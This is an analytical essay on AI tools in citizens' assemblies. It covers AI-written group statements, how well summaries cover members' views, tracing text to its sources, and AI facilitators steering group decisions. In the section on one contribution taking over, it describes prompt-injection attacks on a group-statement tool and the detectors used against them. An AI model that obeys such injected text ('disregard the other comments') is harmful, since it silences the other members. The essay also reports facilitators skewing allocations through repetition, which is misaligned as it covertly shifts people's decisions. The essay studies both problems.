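Several critics think the Habermas Machine is based on a misunderstanding of deliberation. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but questions the nature of the agreement such a system produces, as well as its moral inclusivity and implicit rationality. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine reduces participants to writing and rating opinions in private, so they can't defend a view to one another or ask a question. Henrik Skaug Sætra, in *Computation and Deliberation*, a post on the computing magazine blog BLOG@CACM, similarly describes people sitting in separate pods and talking only to the machine.

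Tessler and colleagues (2026) reply that privacy has advantages, since people may say what they really think if nobody in the group can judge them for it. They concede that private mediation largely lacks the trust, empathy and reciprocity that people can build face to face. They consider it an open empirical question whether a group needs these to write a good proposal or to stand by it later.

The critics slightly understate what participants did, since most gave reasons for their opinions and could criticise the group's statement. But participants saw one another's reasons only if the system put them in a statement. That weakens their claim to joint authorship, which depends on their responding to one another.

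The experiments don't show whether the system works better than talking. Groups that only read one another's opinions remained as divided as before, but they didn't hold a discussion either. Sætra points out that the researchers didn't measure whether participants came to respect or trust one another. Tessler and colleagues cite surveys in which participants usually felt they had influenced the result and often said they had learned about other views. These answers are encouraging about the experience, but people can feel they influenced a result when they didn't.

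Another objection, from Palomo Hernández, is that the system can't conclude that the members' positions are irreconcilable, because it is designed to produce an agreed text. Habermas himself, on this reading, wants people to be open to agreement when they argue but doesn't require them to reach it, and has called consensus "unattainable".

Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can include a clear statement of disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They also describe the system's outputs as proposals that people may criticise, refine, approve or reject. This is a good answer to the claim that AI mediation must force people into a false consensus, but a less convincing defence of the 2024 procedure, in which members could give a statement a low rating but finished by choosing between two AI-written statements. To follow the 2026 description, an assembly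 would need to add an option to reject both.

Palomo Hernández also objects that the system adds up preferences when deliberation should help people reconsider them. The criticism about adding up preferences fits an earlier version from 2022 better, because the 2024 system counts rankings. Some participants' preferences also changed, since in 30 per cent of cases they said their view had moved closer to the group's. But the system is designed to find a text that people will rank highly, whatever their reasons, and it doesn't check whether anyone changed their mind for a good reason.

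The two sides also have opposite worries about trust. Sætra fears that people who regard AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically. Tessler and colleagues are more concerned that people will reject good statements because they distrust algorithms, and recommend explaining the system and demonstrating that it works. If the members' approval is supposed to make a text theirs, too much trust is the more serious problem, because they may approve a text without reading it carefully, whereas a distrustful group will at least have read a good draft before rejecting it.

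The critics are right that the 2024 procedure isn't deliberation if deliberation means exchanging reasons before deciding together. But a group may still own a statement the system writes. The water assembly could argue for two weekends and then have the system write a draft for a facilitator and the members to edit, much as Tessler and colleagues suggest for human mediators.

### Drafting with AI in practice

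The Finnish assembly on energy came closer to this arrangement. ChatGPT condensed the members' factual claims, and small groups then checked whether each claim was relevant, reliable and understandable. The groups revised the claims in response to other groups' comments. Jäske and colleagues report that members rated the preliminary claims 7.3 out of 10 for truthfulness and 4.7 for completeness. The low completeness score may not be a problem at that stage, because people are more willing to change a text that looks unfinished.

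At the last meeting, members voted on the recommendations one at a time on paper forms, and unanimously approved the whole statement by a show of hands. But their ratings of how useful the final recommendations were varied widely, with an average of 6.35 and a standard deviation of 3.10, which is only possible if at least one person gave a score below 4. A few people may have misread the scale, but the figures still fit a familiar situation in which members raise their hands for a document because the process was fair and the work is done, while still doubting parts of it. The unanimous vote is good evidence that members accepted the statement, but not that they endorsed it on reflection.

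The members' claim to have authored the recommendations rests more on the two days they spent merging and rewriting them than on that vote. Jäske and colleagues conclude that participants must be able to check and edit what the AI produces. They did something similar with their own report's summary, which ChatGPT wrote and they checked and edited, according to a note beneath it. Few readers would deny that the summary is theirs, because the researchers knew the research well enough to notice a mistake and could change any sentence.

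An AI assistant can also affect a group's text earlier, by rewriting each person's proposal before the group discusses it. Laouris, Kovacevic and Hallside tested this in an online dialogue in autumn 2023 (*Enhancing structured democratic dialogues*, 2026). Eighteen people, many of them experts, proposed ways to protect humanity from the harmful effects of AI. Twelve agreed to let ChatGPT-4 rewrite one of their explanations to make it more specific, measurable, assignable and relevant. They could then use as much of the new version as they liked.

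Seven of the twelve said the assistant had improved their explanation at least "a lot", while five answered "somewhat" or "not at all". Nearly all thought it had made their proposal more measurable and clearer about who should act, but half said their proposal was no more specific. Laouris and colleagues describe a third of the participants as sceptical, but say these participants still endorsed organisers using AI revisions.

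The evidence for that endorsement is weak. In the final question, participants could say only that they would prefer to use the AI themselves, or that they would find it helpful for the organisers to run it and send them a version to correct and approve. Five chose the first answer and seven chose the second, but none could answer that they would rather do without the AI. With twelve participants, the study is also too small to show how common any of these attitudes are.

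The corrections are more informative than the ratings. In several cases the assistant left out the author's original explanation, and the author had to put it back. One author deleted a closing summary that seemed unnecessary, and another wrote replies to the assistant's suggestions. These people treated the rewrite as a draft that was theirs to change.

Making a proposal measurable or assignable changes its substance as well as its style. If a resident proposes that factories should reuse more water and the assistant adds "by at least 40 per cent within two years", it has made two policy choices for her. She may approve them simply because they sound sensible. Laouris and colleagues suggest a better method for future versions, which is to ask the author who should act, by when, and how to measure success. The resident would then have to choose the target and deadline herself, or realise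 that she had none in mind.

### One draft, several drafts, or a draft to amend

Suppose the water assembly's facilitator notices the drafting fault in time. On Sunday morning she tells the members that the model came up with the plan for 24, 38 and 8 units without drawing on their discussion. They ask an agronomist about the orchards and an engineer about the cooling water, argue about whether an equal cut would be fairer, and pass the model's plan by 27 votes to 3.

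The text and the count are the same as before, but this time the decision is the members' own. They knew what they were choosing and chose it for reasons they had discussed. Their shared intention settled how to divide the water, even though they didn't write the plan or come up with its figures. Approval can therefore be enough when the members make the decision as they approve the text. If they approve the text as a record of an earlier decision, approval is enough only if the record is accurate.

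A single polished draft is safest as a record of a decision already made. If the members have already voted for the equal cut, they can check in a few minutes that the document lists 21, 35 and 14. A single draft is a poor way to make the decision itself, because the result may depend on what happens if the members reject it. Suppose a rejection would bring in an old emergency plan that gives the farms only 25 units. Members who most want the equal cut might still pass a draft that gives the farms 38, and their votes would show only that they thought the emergency plan was worse. A vote on a single draft counts for little unless the members have time to write another one and a real chance of adopting it.

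**Several rival drafts.** A choice of drafts lets members settle whatever the drafts disagree about. Imagine that the tool offers three plans:

| Draft | Households | Farms | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 31 | 14 |
| B | 21 | 35 | 14 |
| C | 18 | 38 | 14 |

Members who choose B decide how to share water between households and farms, but not how much industry gets, because every draft gives it 14 units. The same problem can affect the Habermas Machine, whose statements all come from one model and are screened using the same predictions before anyone sees them. A group can reduce the problem by asking what the drafts have in common, adding a draft of its own and allowing a vote for none of them.

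Amending a draft gives members more control over its details, and the Finnish experience suggests that ordinary people can do it well. But requiring them to change something could lead to trivial edits, such as replacing "should" with "must", that leave the figures unchanged. An unamended clause is also ambiguous, since the members may have agreed with it or never reached it. The draft could instead leave the important choices blank and list what each table proposed. If the members debate the blanks and fill in 21, 35 and 14 themselves, it matters little who wrote the surrounding sentences.

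## Whether members' views can be found in the result

Members who make the important choices themselves still depend on summaries to learn what people at other tables said, and on a drafter to put their choices into sentences. They can check this work for coverage, which is the extent to which members' views appear in the result. They can also trace a passage in the result back to the members' contributions it came from, using a record called provenance.

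A text can have good provenance but poor coverage, or the reverse. A summary that quotes one dairy farmer word for word and ignores the other 29 members has good provenance but poor coverage. If a summary reports every table's views correctly but adds a water tariff that nobody mentioned, its coverage is full, but the tariff can't be traced to any member.

### Which opinions go missing

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested coverage on 3,000 written opinions. The researchers put each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, to a different group of 300 Americans. Eighteen language models then summarised between 10 and 300 opinions at a time.

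To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on ratings from another 4,500 people. Each had written an opinion, read an AI summary and rated how well it reflected their perspective. The model predicts this rating on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.125 corresponds to one point on the five-point scale the raters used.

To study minorities more closely, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether American tariffs would do good or harm, and how AI had changed people's lives. They also asked each participant, "Do you think your opinion differs from that of most Americans?" Every model's summaries reflected the views of those who said yes less well than the views of everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI.

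The researchers also used software to find unusual opinions. It converted each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. On tariffs, it flagged the 10% of texts on each side that were least like their neighbours. These opinions scored about 0.03 lower than the rest, and a similar method gave a gap of 0.04 on AI. Across the ten original questions, the gap averaged 0.036 and was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of only 0.001.

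A gap of 0.036 is modest, about three tenths of a point on the five-point scale. But every model had it, so an organiser can't expect to remove it by switching to another model.

In these results, "minority" can mean people who felt alone in their opinion or people whose texts the software flagged as unusual within their side of the tariff question. Fewer than one in ten of the people in either group were in both. Many of those who felt alone had written something ordinary, such as that they weren't sure about tariffs and wanted more data. Because the software compared texts within each side, it found people with rare reasons rather than people on the losing side. One text it flagged came from somebody who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. A short summary of 1,000 opinions can fairly leave that out. An assembly of 30 has less reason to leave out an unusual member's view, because that member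 may know something about the irrigation channels that nobody else does.

The scoring model is another reason for caution. Its scores had a correlation of only about 0.5 with people's own ratings (1 would be perfect agreement), although the best general-purpose model reached only about 0.2. The scoring model may also underrate how well a summary reflects an oddly worded opinion, which would produce a gap even if the person who wrote the opinion saw none. Comparing random groups can't rule this out. The researchers also didn't compare the models' summaries with those of human note-takers, who may lose just as many unusual opinions.

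### What a bloc of ten can claim

A summary can score well on average and still leave out part of the group. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) therefore seek a guarantee that people are represented in proportion to their numbers. They combine a language model with the mathematics of voting to turn many written opinions into a short list of statements. The statements may contradict one another, because each is meant for a different part of the group.

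Suppose the water assembly wants three statements for its 30 members. A member can rate how well a statement captures her view from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"). The procedure then has three steps:

1. Among all possible statements, find the one whose tenth-highest rating is highest. In effect, this looks for the ten people who can agree most strongly on something.
2. Put that statement on the list, assign it to the ten members who rate it highest, and set those members aside.
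3. Do the same with the remaining 20 members, then with the last ten.

Fish and colleagues prove that the resulting list has a property they call balanced justified representation. If ten or more members would all rate the same statement at, say, 5 or above, then the list must give at least one of them a statement that they rate at 5 or above.

So a bloc of ten with a shared view is guaranteed a good statement for at least one of its members, but not for all ten. Until the procedure sets aside the first member of the bloc, all ten are still available, so it could choose their shared statement, whose tenth-highest rating is at least 5. Any statement it chooses instead must have a tenth-highest rating at least as high. The first member of the bloc to be set aside is therefore set aside with a statement that she rates 5 or higher.

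The other nine can do much worse. Imagine that only four statements are worth considering, and that the members would rate them as follows.

| Members | Equal cut | Save the orchards | Protect homes | "Share the water fairly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine | 6 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A pensioner | 6 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Nine | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Eleven | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

Ten members, including the pensioner, would rate "Save the orchards" at 5. But ten members rate "Equal cut" at 6, so the procedure chooses that first and assigns the pensioner to it. That leaves nine supporters of the orchards, one too few for their statement to be chosen, and the procedure chooses "Protect homes" next. The last ten members are those nine and one person who wanted to protect homes, and the vague statement is the only one they can all tolerate. The final list never mentions the orchards, but it still satisfies the guarantee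 because the pensioner is happy with "Equal cut".

Larger blocs get a stronger guarantee. At most nine members of any bloc can end up below their level, because ten such members would break the rule. The rule therefore guarantees good statements to at least 11 members of a bloc of 20, but to none in a bloc of nine.

The proof assumes that the model can perfectly predict how any member would rate any statement, including one nobody has seen before, and can perfectly identify the best statement among all those that anyone could write. Fish and colleagues found that GPT-4o's predicted ratings were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. It was worse at finding groups of people who might agree, so the researchers used a conventional clustering program for that.

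Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, work out how much such errors weaken the guarantee. If predictions can be off by up to one point, a modified procedure can guarantee only that one member of a bloc that agrees at level 5 gets a statement she rates 3 or higher. If the model also finds statements with only 80 per cent of the support that the best one would have had, the bloc needs 13 members instead of ten. These formulas use the largest possible error, which is unknown for GPT-4o. Its average error is 0.93, but its errors about particular people could be much larger.

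The statements can still capture people's views well. Fish and colleagues collected the views of 100 Americans on abortion policy, produced five statements and showed them to a new sample of 100 people. The researchers assigned each person in the new sample to one of the statements, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". Only one rated it below "well".

For the water assembly, such a list would be most useful between the weekends, when members want to know what everybody thinks. It can't replace the rationing plan, because three statements that contradict one another don't specify how to divide 70 units of water.

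### Tracing a passage back to its source

The 84 satisfied Americans contributed nothing to the statements they approved of. Their approval shows that the statements covered opinions like theirs, but it isn't evidence of where the text came from.

One of Boehmer and colleagues' comparisons also shows that a model can match people's views fairly well without having read any of them. They had GPT-4o write a set of opinions about an obesity drug, telling it only the topic and the word limit. They then used GPT-4o separately to predict how 80 patients who had reviewed the drug would rate these opinions. The predicted ratings averaged 3.15 out of 6, compared with only 2.75 for opinions that GPT-4o wrote in one step after reading all 80 reviews. Reading the contributions did help on the other three sets of texts, and the researchers' full procedure scored highest on all four.

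Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a method for finding out where each passage came from:

1. Split the text into clauses of about 10 to 25 tokens (words or parts of words).
2. Score how similar each clause is to each participant's contributions.
3. Remove the contributions that look like the source, have the model write the clause again, and measure how much it changes. This is the knockout test.
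4. Record any places where participants explicitly referred to one another.
5. Report a level of confidence, which is higher when the similarity scores and the knockout test agree.

A member could then ask which clauses her remark influenced, or why a clause is in the text. The answer might be that contributions 47 and 92 probably influenced it, with a confidence of 0.78, give or take 0.09. Zaghouani proposes this framework for others to test and reports no results from using it. The confidence figures would mean little until people had traced many clauses by hand and compared their answers with the system's.

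The knockout test is needed because similarity between a member's view and the draft doesn't show that the view influenced the draft. If a farmer says that the orchards must survive and the draft makes the same point, the tool may have taken it from her, from another member or from the briefing, or it may write the same thing about any drought. A loose match can also hide an omission. In an example Zaghouani invents, 12 participants in a discussion of city transport want vehicles that wheelchair users can board, and the draft reduces this to "inclusive design".

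Removing a contribution and generating the text again comes closer to showing whether the contribution affected the result. But a language model rarely writes the same text twice, so a clause may disappear by chance. The tester therefore has to compare many versions generated with the contribution to many generated without it. If two farmers made the same point, removing either farmer's contribution may change nothing, and the tester could wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The tester can avoid this by removing, as a group, all the contributions that make that point.

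The test also covers only the last step, from transcript to draft. Suppose a quiet member asks on the first morning whether the factories could reuse their cooling water, and by the second weekend half the room is discussing it. Deleting her question from the transcript leaves the later remarks in place, so the draft stays the same, even though the idea might never have come up without her.

Wang and Kuang (2026) make a simpler demand in *Beyond One User and One Model*. They want AI tools that help teams of researchers analyse interviews to link every theme or summary to the quotes that support it, and to flag what was left out. These links let people with no technical skill see when a theme has no support or merges experiences that should stay apart, though they can't prove that the theme came from the quotes. An assembly could start using such links now.

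### Following ideas through a real assembly

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *An AI-Powered Framework for Analyzing Collective Idea Evolution in Deliberative Assemblies*, traced ideas from the discussion to the result. They held a three-day assembly of 19 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on how the university could become more sustainable. Everyone wore a microphone, and the recordings came to more than 40 hours of audio and about 6,300 turns of speech. The students wrote 29 recommendations themselves and passed 16, each with at least 80 per cent approval.

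A language model then searched the transcripts for suggestions and found 488. The researchers measured how close in meaning each suggestion was to the recommendations and examined the 100 furthest away. They read the 54 that were concrete proposals and judged that 13 were distinct, workable ideas the assembly had overlooked. The other 46 mostly expressed priorities and values or overlapped with existing recommendations.

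Poole-Dayan and colleagues take most of the gaps as a sign of healthy deliberation, in which people raise many ideas and drop the weaker ones. That may be right, but they also say they couldn't determine why the assembly missed particular suggestions. The 13 lost ideas are still a useful comparison because the assembly's members wrote their own recommendations. An AI drafter that loses a few ideas isn't necessarily doing worse than people do.

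A missing idea can be a good sign if the members considered it and decided against it, as they did with one proposal. On the second day, the students gave preliminary approval to a recommendation that MIT should sell its investments in fossil fuels. On the third day, an expert explained that the investments were a tiny part of the university's endowment, and that selling them would be difficult and would hardly affect the companies. Seven students withdrew their support, which fell below 80 per cent. One of them had said earlier that selling would be worthwhile as a statement, but according to the transcripts, the conversation with the expert "flipped" her perspective. Someone who saw only the final list might conclude that the students had never cared about the issue, and a coverage score would have counted the proposal as lost rather than rejected.

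### A clause that nobody said

The expert at MIT influenced the result without taking it away from the students, because they heard the argument, could question it and then voted. An AI drafter can also add material that no member thought of, so the members need a way to tell which additions are acceptable. Suppose the water assembly's tool drafts this recommendation:

"Farms should receive 37 units, so that the orchards survive. Industry should receive 8, because the factories can reuse their cooling water. Households should receive the remaining 25. Households that exceed their share should pay a higher price for the excess."

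The organisers compare each clause with the transcripts. They then generate the recommendation 20 times from the full transcripts. For each clause, they generate it another 20 times, leaving out the remarks that the clause seems to be based on. The numbers are invented.

| Clause | Closest remark in the transcripts | Similarity | Appears with the remarks | Appears without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
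| Farms get 37 units | "If the orchards need 37, give them 37" | 0.91 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Industry gets 8 units | "The factories can manage on 8" | 0.88 | 19 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Households get 25 units | "Whatever is left goes to the homes" | 0.64 | 20 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| A higher price for excess use | "People who waste water should be ashamed" | 0.71 | 17 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

The third clause looks the most suspicious on similarity alone, because it is the only one below 0.7, the provisional threshold Zaghouani suggests for deciding whether a text adequately represents a group of contributions. The knockout test instead casts doubt on the fourth clause. The tool proposes a higher price whether or not anyone has complained about waste, so the clause didn't come from that complaint.

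Nobody said "25" either, but that figure is a fair inference. The members settled on 37 and 8 units out of 70 and wanted the rest to go to households, so anyone who accepts those decisions must also accept 25. The higher price doesn't follow in this way. A member can want strict limits and still prefer warnings or a cut-off valve, perhaps because a higher price lets rich households pay to keep using more water.

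The drafter should take more care with inferences when different majorities accept the premises, as they did in the votes on the orchards and the cooling water. The drafter should treat a conclusion as the group's only if the same members accept all the premises, or if the group has agreed to be bound by its votes on them.

The figure of 37 units is expert input from an agronomist, but the members asked for it, discussed it and decided to act on it. If the agronomist had sent it straight to the drafting tool, the clause would have an equally clear source, but the members would have had no part in it. A provenance record should therefore list experts and briefing papers separately from members, and show whether any member took up their input. It should also note who wrote the briefing. If an AI model condensed the briefing and added the idea of a higher price, the clause would appear to have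 a respectable source even though the idea came from the model.

That leaves the higher price as the model's own addition. It may be an excellent idea, and the members can make it theirs by debating and adopting it, as they could with the model's whole plan, but only if they know that no member proposed it. The organisers could print the clause in a different colour with a note saying so, which would take a few minutes and give the members something definite to debate.

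### When one contribution takes over

When somebody manipulates the tool, a result can also have coverage without provenance, or the reverse. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studied how well AI-written statements represent a divided group and how easily one participant can redirect them.

Gudiño-Rosero used Swiss parliamentary records to build AI agents that stood in for individual politicians. A model drafted a joint statement for each party and revised it over five rounds in response to the agents' comments. The final statements usually covered more of a party's internal factions than its official press release did, though less reliably for the two socially conservative parties. The comparison is limited because the agents, rather than the politicians, did the rating, and because parties write press releases partly to look united. Gudiño-Rosero also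 warns that a smoothly written statement may let each faction recognise its own concern while hiding from readers that the factions disagree.

Gudiño-Rosero took opinions from the British experiments with the Habermas Machine and replaced one participant's opinion with a prompt injection, a text meant to manipulate the model, such as an instruction to ignore the other participants. Ordinary language models were widely vulnerable to this, especially when the group was almost evenly divided and when the text read like a sober instruction. The problem was substantially reduced by combining a detector for such texts, a more structured way of presenting the opinions and extra training. However, attackers may respond to better detectors with cleverer texts.

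A group statement can pass every test of provenance even when one member has manipulated the tool that wrote it. Suppose a farmer types into the water assembly's app that the tool should disregard the other comments and report support for 45 units for the farms, and the tool does so. The sentence about 45 units closely resembles her comment and disappears when the organisers remove that comment. The record would also correctly name her as the source.

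Measuring coverage would reveal the problem, because the views of the other 29 members would be missing from the summary. A knockout test that removed each member's contribution in turn would also reveal it, because removing hers would reverse the summary and removing any other would change little. The organisers would still have to read what she wrote before accusing her of anything, since one honest opinion can also decide the result in a group split 15 to 15.

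## How AI facilitators change what groups decide

Tracing a draft back to the transcripts can't show how a facilitator affected what people said. If an AI facilitator keeps returning to one farmer's proposal of 38 units until her table supports it, a draft that gives the farms 38 units will match the transcripts, and the record will correctly trace the figure to her. Since 2025, researchers have published several experiments on AI in live discussion, most of which compared groups with and without AI.

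### Steering compared with informing, persuading and manipulating

Steering is the directional shift that a facilitator causes in a group's decision. It is an effect on the result, whereas informing, persuading and manipulating are ways of changing what people believe or want. Suppose each of the water assembly's five tables would give the farms about 35 units without a facilitator.

An AI facilitator informs the tables if it tells them that the factories can reuse their cooling water and shows them the engineer's report. It persuades them if it argues that the farms should get 38 units because a dead orchard takes years to replace, while a household can manage one summer without watering the lawn. Members know that it is taking a side and can argue back. It manipulates them if it falsely tells each table that the other four have already settled on 38. Members may then give way for a reason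 they would drop if they knew the truth.

Now suppose the AI only summarises. One person at each table has proposed 38 units, and the AI includes that figure in every summary but mentions each of the other proposals once. The summaries are true and add no new facts or arguments. If the tables settle on 37 units on average, the AI has steered them without informing or persuading anyone. Whether this is manipulation is debatable, but the case is stronger if somebody designed the summaries to favour the farms.

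Informing can also steer, since news of the cooling water may lead every table to cut industry's share.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process interventions, such as keeping time or inviting quiet members to speak, from content interventions, in which facilitators contribute their own judgements or information. Limiting an AI facilitator to process interventions does not necessarily prevent it from steering the group, because summarising counts as process and a summary can favour one proposal by repeating it.

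### Five minutes to divide a donation

The clearest evidence of steering by AI facilitators comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind. They ran two studies with 879 participants in groups of three (a few people took part twice). In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and privately divided it again. The average of their final answers became the group's allocation. The researchers donated $7,200 to the nine charities, giving more weight to groups whose members agreed more closely.

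The first study had 68 groups and compared three models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini. All three had the same short instruction to help the group reach agreement on an exact split. The second had 225 groups and used only Gemini. Each group had one round without AI, one with a facilitator that summarised the discussion, and one with a facilitator that looked for six common problems, such as a silent member or a hasty agreement, and responded with a question or prompt. Parisi and colleagues call this second strategy "principles-based". Under both strategies, the AI had instructions to be neutral and not to introduce its own ideas.

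Neither strategy increased agreement significantly more than discussion without AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, agreement rose by an average of 28.9 points without AI, 31.8 with the summarising facilitator and 26.4 with the principles-based one. The facilitators had little room to increase agreement further, because at least half of the discussions without AI ended in complete agreement.

The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less of the budget in rounds with the principles-based facilitator than in rounds without AI, and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. If every round had counted equally, the two facilitators together would have cost the fund about $65 of the $6,281 given away in the second study. That is a small sum, but the same shift in a city's budget could close a women's refuge. An organiser who measured only agreement would not have noticed the change in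 allocations.

Parisi and colleagues also report that, in the first study, Gemini increased the International Fund for Animal Welfare's share. This evidence is weaker because every group in that study had an AI facilitator, so the comparison relies on people from the second study.

### How repetition could shift an allocation

After reading the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suggest that the AI often turned unusual proposals into reference points by restating them. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just heard, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A tidy summary may also make a stray suggestion look like a serious option. Shifts tended to be larger for charities on which people without AI disagreed more, which fits this explanation because there were more unusual proposals to repeat.

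In one discussion, a member gave 40 per cent to each of two animal charities and 20 per cent to housing for orphans. Another split everything between the animal charities but said, "I can definitely change". Gemini mentioned the second split in five messages in a row, first as one of two proposals and then as the one to agree on. The group accepted it, which left nothing for the orphans. Gemini also asked twice whether anyone wanted to keep some money for the orphans, and the first member had offered to switch after hearing the other split only once. The transcript shows how anchoring might work, but this group could easily have reached the same result by itself.

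GPT-5 mini went further in another discussion and offered three splits before any member had given a number. Two members later chose "option b" and "option c". The AI then calculated a series of averages and asked people to accept them. In the last average, it counted a member as wanting 40 per cent for a rainforest charity, although that member had just said 20. The mistake raised the charity's proposed share from about 14 per cent to 21. The group ran out of time before reaching an agreement.

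Anchoring doesn't fully explain the result for the Global Fund for Women. If some unusual proposals gave the fund a lot and others gave it very little, repeating them would raise some groups' allocations and lower others', and the average might not change. For repetition to have lowered the average, the AI must have repeated more low proposals than high ones, or the low ones must have had more effect. Gemini may also have favoured certain causes in its wording. Having the AI repeat randomly chosen proposals could separate these explanations, but Parisi and colleagues didn't vary what it repeated.

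### How much weight the result can bear

Parisi and colleagues planned to study agreement, preferences and the course of the discussion. They describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory, and they didn't choose the sample size with it in mind. Two strategies and nine charities allow 18 comparisons, of which about one would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. The result for the Global Fund for Women is much stronger, with a reported p-value below 0.001, which would stay below 0.02 even after multiplying by 18 to allow for the number of comparisons.

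Clustering is a more serious concern. Three people who have just agreed on a split give three nearly identical answers, which carry little more information than one. Parisi and colleagues used a standard test that treats observations as independent, and they report no correction for group membership. If the test counted members separately and they agreed perfectly, the margin of error would be about 1.7 times what the test assumed. A p-value just under 0.001 would become about 0.06, and the result would not be significant after correcting for 18 comparisons. The original p-value may have been far below 0.001, in which case the result could still hold.

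The fund lost money under both strategies, but these results are not independent, because both comparisons use the same rounds without AI. Each charity came up in only about 75 of those rounds, so if the participants in the fund's rounds happened to like it unusually well, it would appear to lose money under any facilitator.

The studies also had no human facilitators, so their results can't show whether an AI steers a group more than a person would. Discussion leaders in São Tomé appear to have affected their groups' answers too. Participants in the studies typed for only five minutes, which gave them little time to recover from an anchor, while the water assembly has two weekends.

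These findings are good reason to suspect that a facilitator with neutral instructions can change how a group allocates money, but 5.5 points is not yet a reliable estimate of the size of the effect. Organisers should still take the risk seriously, because the suspected cause is ordinary summarising, one of the main reasons for using an AI facilitator.

### When members hold different facts

Some experiments test whether AI can help a group use what its members already know. Alsobay and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, put 1,475 people into 281 discussions about which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event. Five members in each group received different sets of facts. Every set made a city called Myloria look best, but anyone who saw all the facts would have preferred Eldoron. Each group had either no facilitator, a short message encouraging members to share information,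 an untrained human facilitator, or GPT-4o as its facilitator. Neither the human nor the AI facilitator received any facts about the cities.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator, and about two and a half more than groups with a human facilitator. The AI seems to have done this partly by calling on people. It addressed a member directly in 68 per cent of its messages, compared with 25 per cent for the human facilitators.

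The extra facts had no significant effect on the decision. Of the groups with AI, 23 per cent chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent of groups without a facilitator. If the AI groups had decided by counting the good and bad points that came up in their own discussions, 63 per cent would have chosen Eldoron. Many apparently had enough information but stayed with the city they had liked at the start. With 70 groups in each condition, the margin of error on the eight-point difference is about 15 points, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of the AI.

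Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, got a different result from a similar task. In their experiment, 138 groups of three had to choose the best of three job candidates. Without AI, 32.6 per cent of groups unanimously chose the right one, compared with 56.5 per cent when an AI wrote either to the whole group or privately to each member. The AI didn't know who the best candidate was. It summarised, prompted quiet members and suggested an alternative when a group seemed to be agreeing too soon.

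Several differences could explain the contrast. Córdova and colleagues told participants to identify the best candidate by counting "exceptional" ratings, whereas people choosing a city had to judge how much a humid climate matters. Their AI also wrote only when another model predicted that a message would help, while GPT-4o wrote every 90 seconds. The AI may also have improved results partly by getting members to agree, more than by helping them identify the best candidate. A group succeeded only if all three members chose the right candidate, and groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate, right or wrong. In private mode, the AI raised the success rate just as much without significantly increasing how much hidden information came out about the right candidate.

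These groups' decisions moved towards the best candidate because the facts the members held favoured that candidate. If the researchers had swapped the candidates' ratings, the same AI would presumably have helped groups choose someone else. By contrast, the summariser that keeps repeating 38 units could push the tables towards 37 even if everything they knew favoured 35.

### Adding arguments and preparing members

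A facilitator can also bring in reasons that nobody in the group has mentioned. In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025) built a bot for ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare. They compiled a list of arguments from the answers of 66 experts in politics, academia and civil society. Three times in each discussion, the bot checked which arguments were missing, picked one at random and posted a message asking whether people had considered it.

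In two experiments, with 1,786 and 2,611 people, participants raised or responded to more distinct arguments when the bot was present. In the first, groups averaged 16.2 arguments with the bot and 14.7 without it. Some of the increase may just be people answering the bot. Telling participants that it was an AI did not significantly change how many arguments they used.

Picking arguments at random stops the bot from favouring any of them during the discussion, but it doesn't correct a lopsided list. If the water authority's list had nine arguments for protecting industry and three for protecting farms, a random choice would bring up industry three times as often. Whoever writes the list would have power over what every table discusses. The members could reduce this power by adding their own arguments to the list before the discussion starts.

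AI can also influence people before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, assigned 1,173 Americans to one of three activities before they discussed a disputed policy in groups of three. Some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views, their assumptions and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing without AI, and the rest watched an unrelated video. Discussions after the chatbot scored somewhat higher on a standard index of quality, which rewards giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The same model ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores may have been biased toward reasoning like its own, although the researchers checked them against scores from another model and human readers.

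By the end, people in all three conditions had changed their opinions in the same direction and by about the same amount, an average of 0.73 to 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. With the chatbot, more of the change came early.

| Activity before the discussion | Changed their rating before meeting the group | Average change before meeting | Average change during the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
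| Chatbot | 30.1% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Unrelated video | 17.4% | 0.24 | 0.70 |

Li and colleagues take the similar totals as a sign that the chatbot didn't systematically steer people. This is reasonable, though the matching direction supports it more than the matching size does, since people can move equally far in opposite directions. But the timing could matter for authorship. A farmer who changes her mind at the table has exchanged reasons with the people she is deciding with. If she changes it alone with a chatbot, the others may never learn why unless she tells them.

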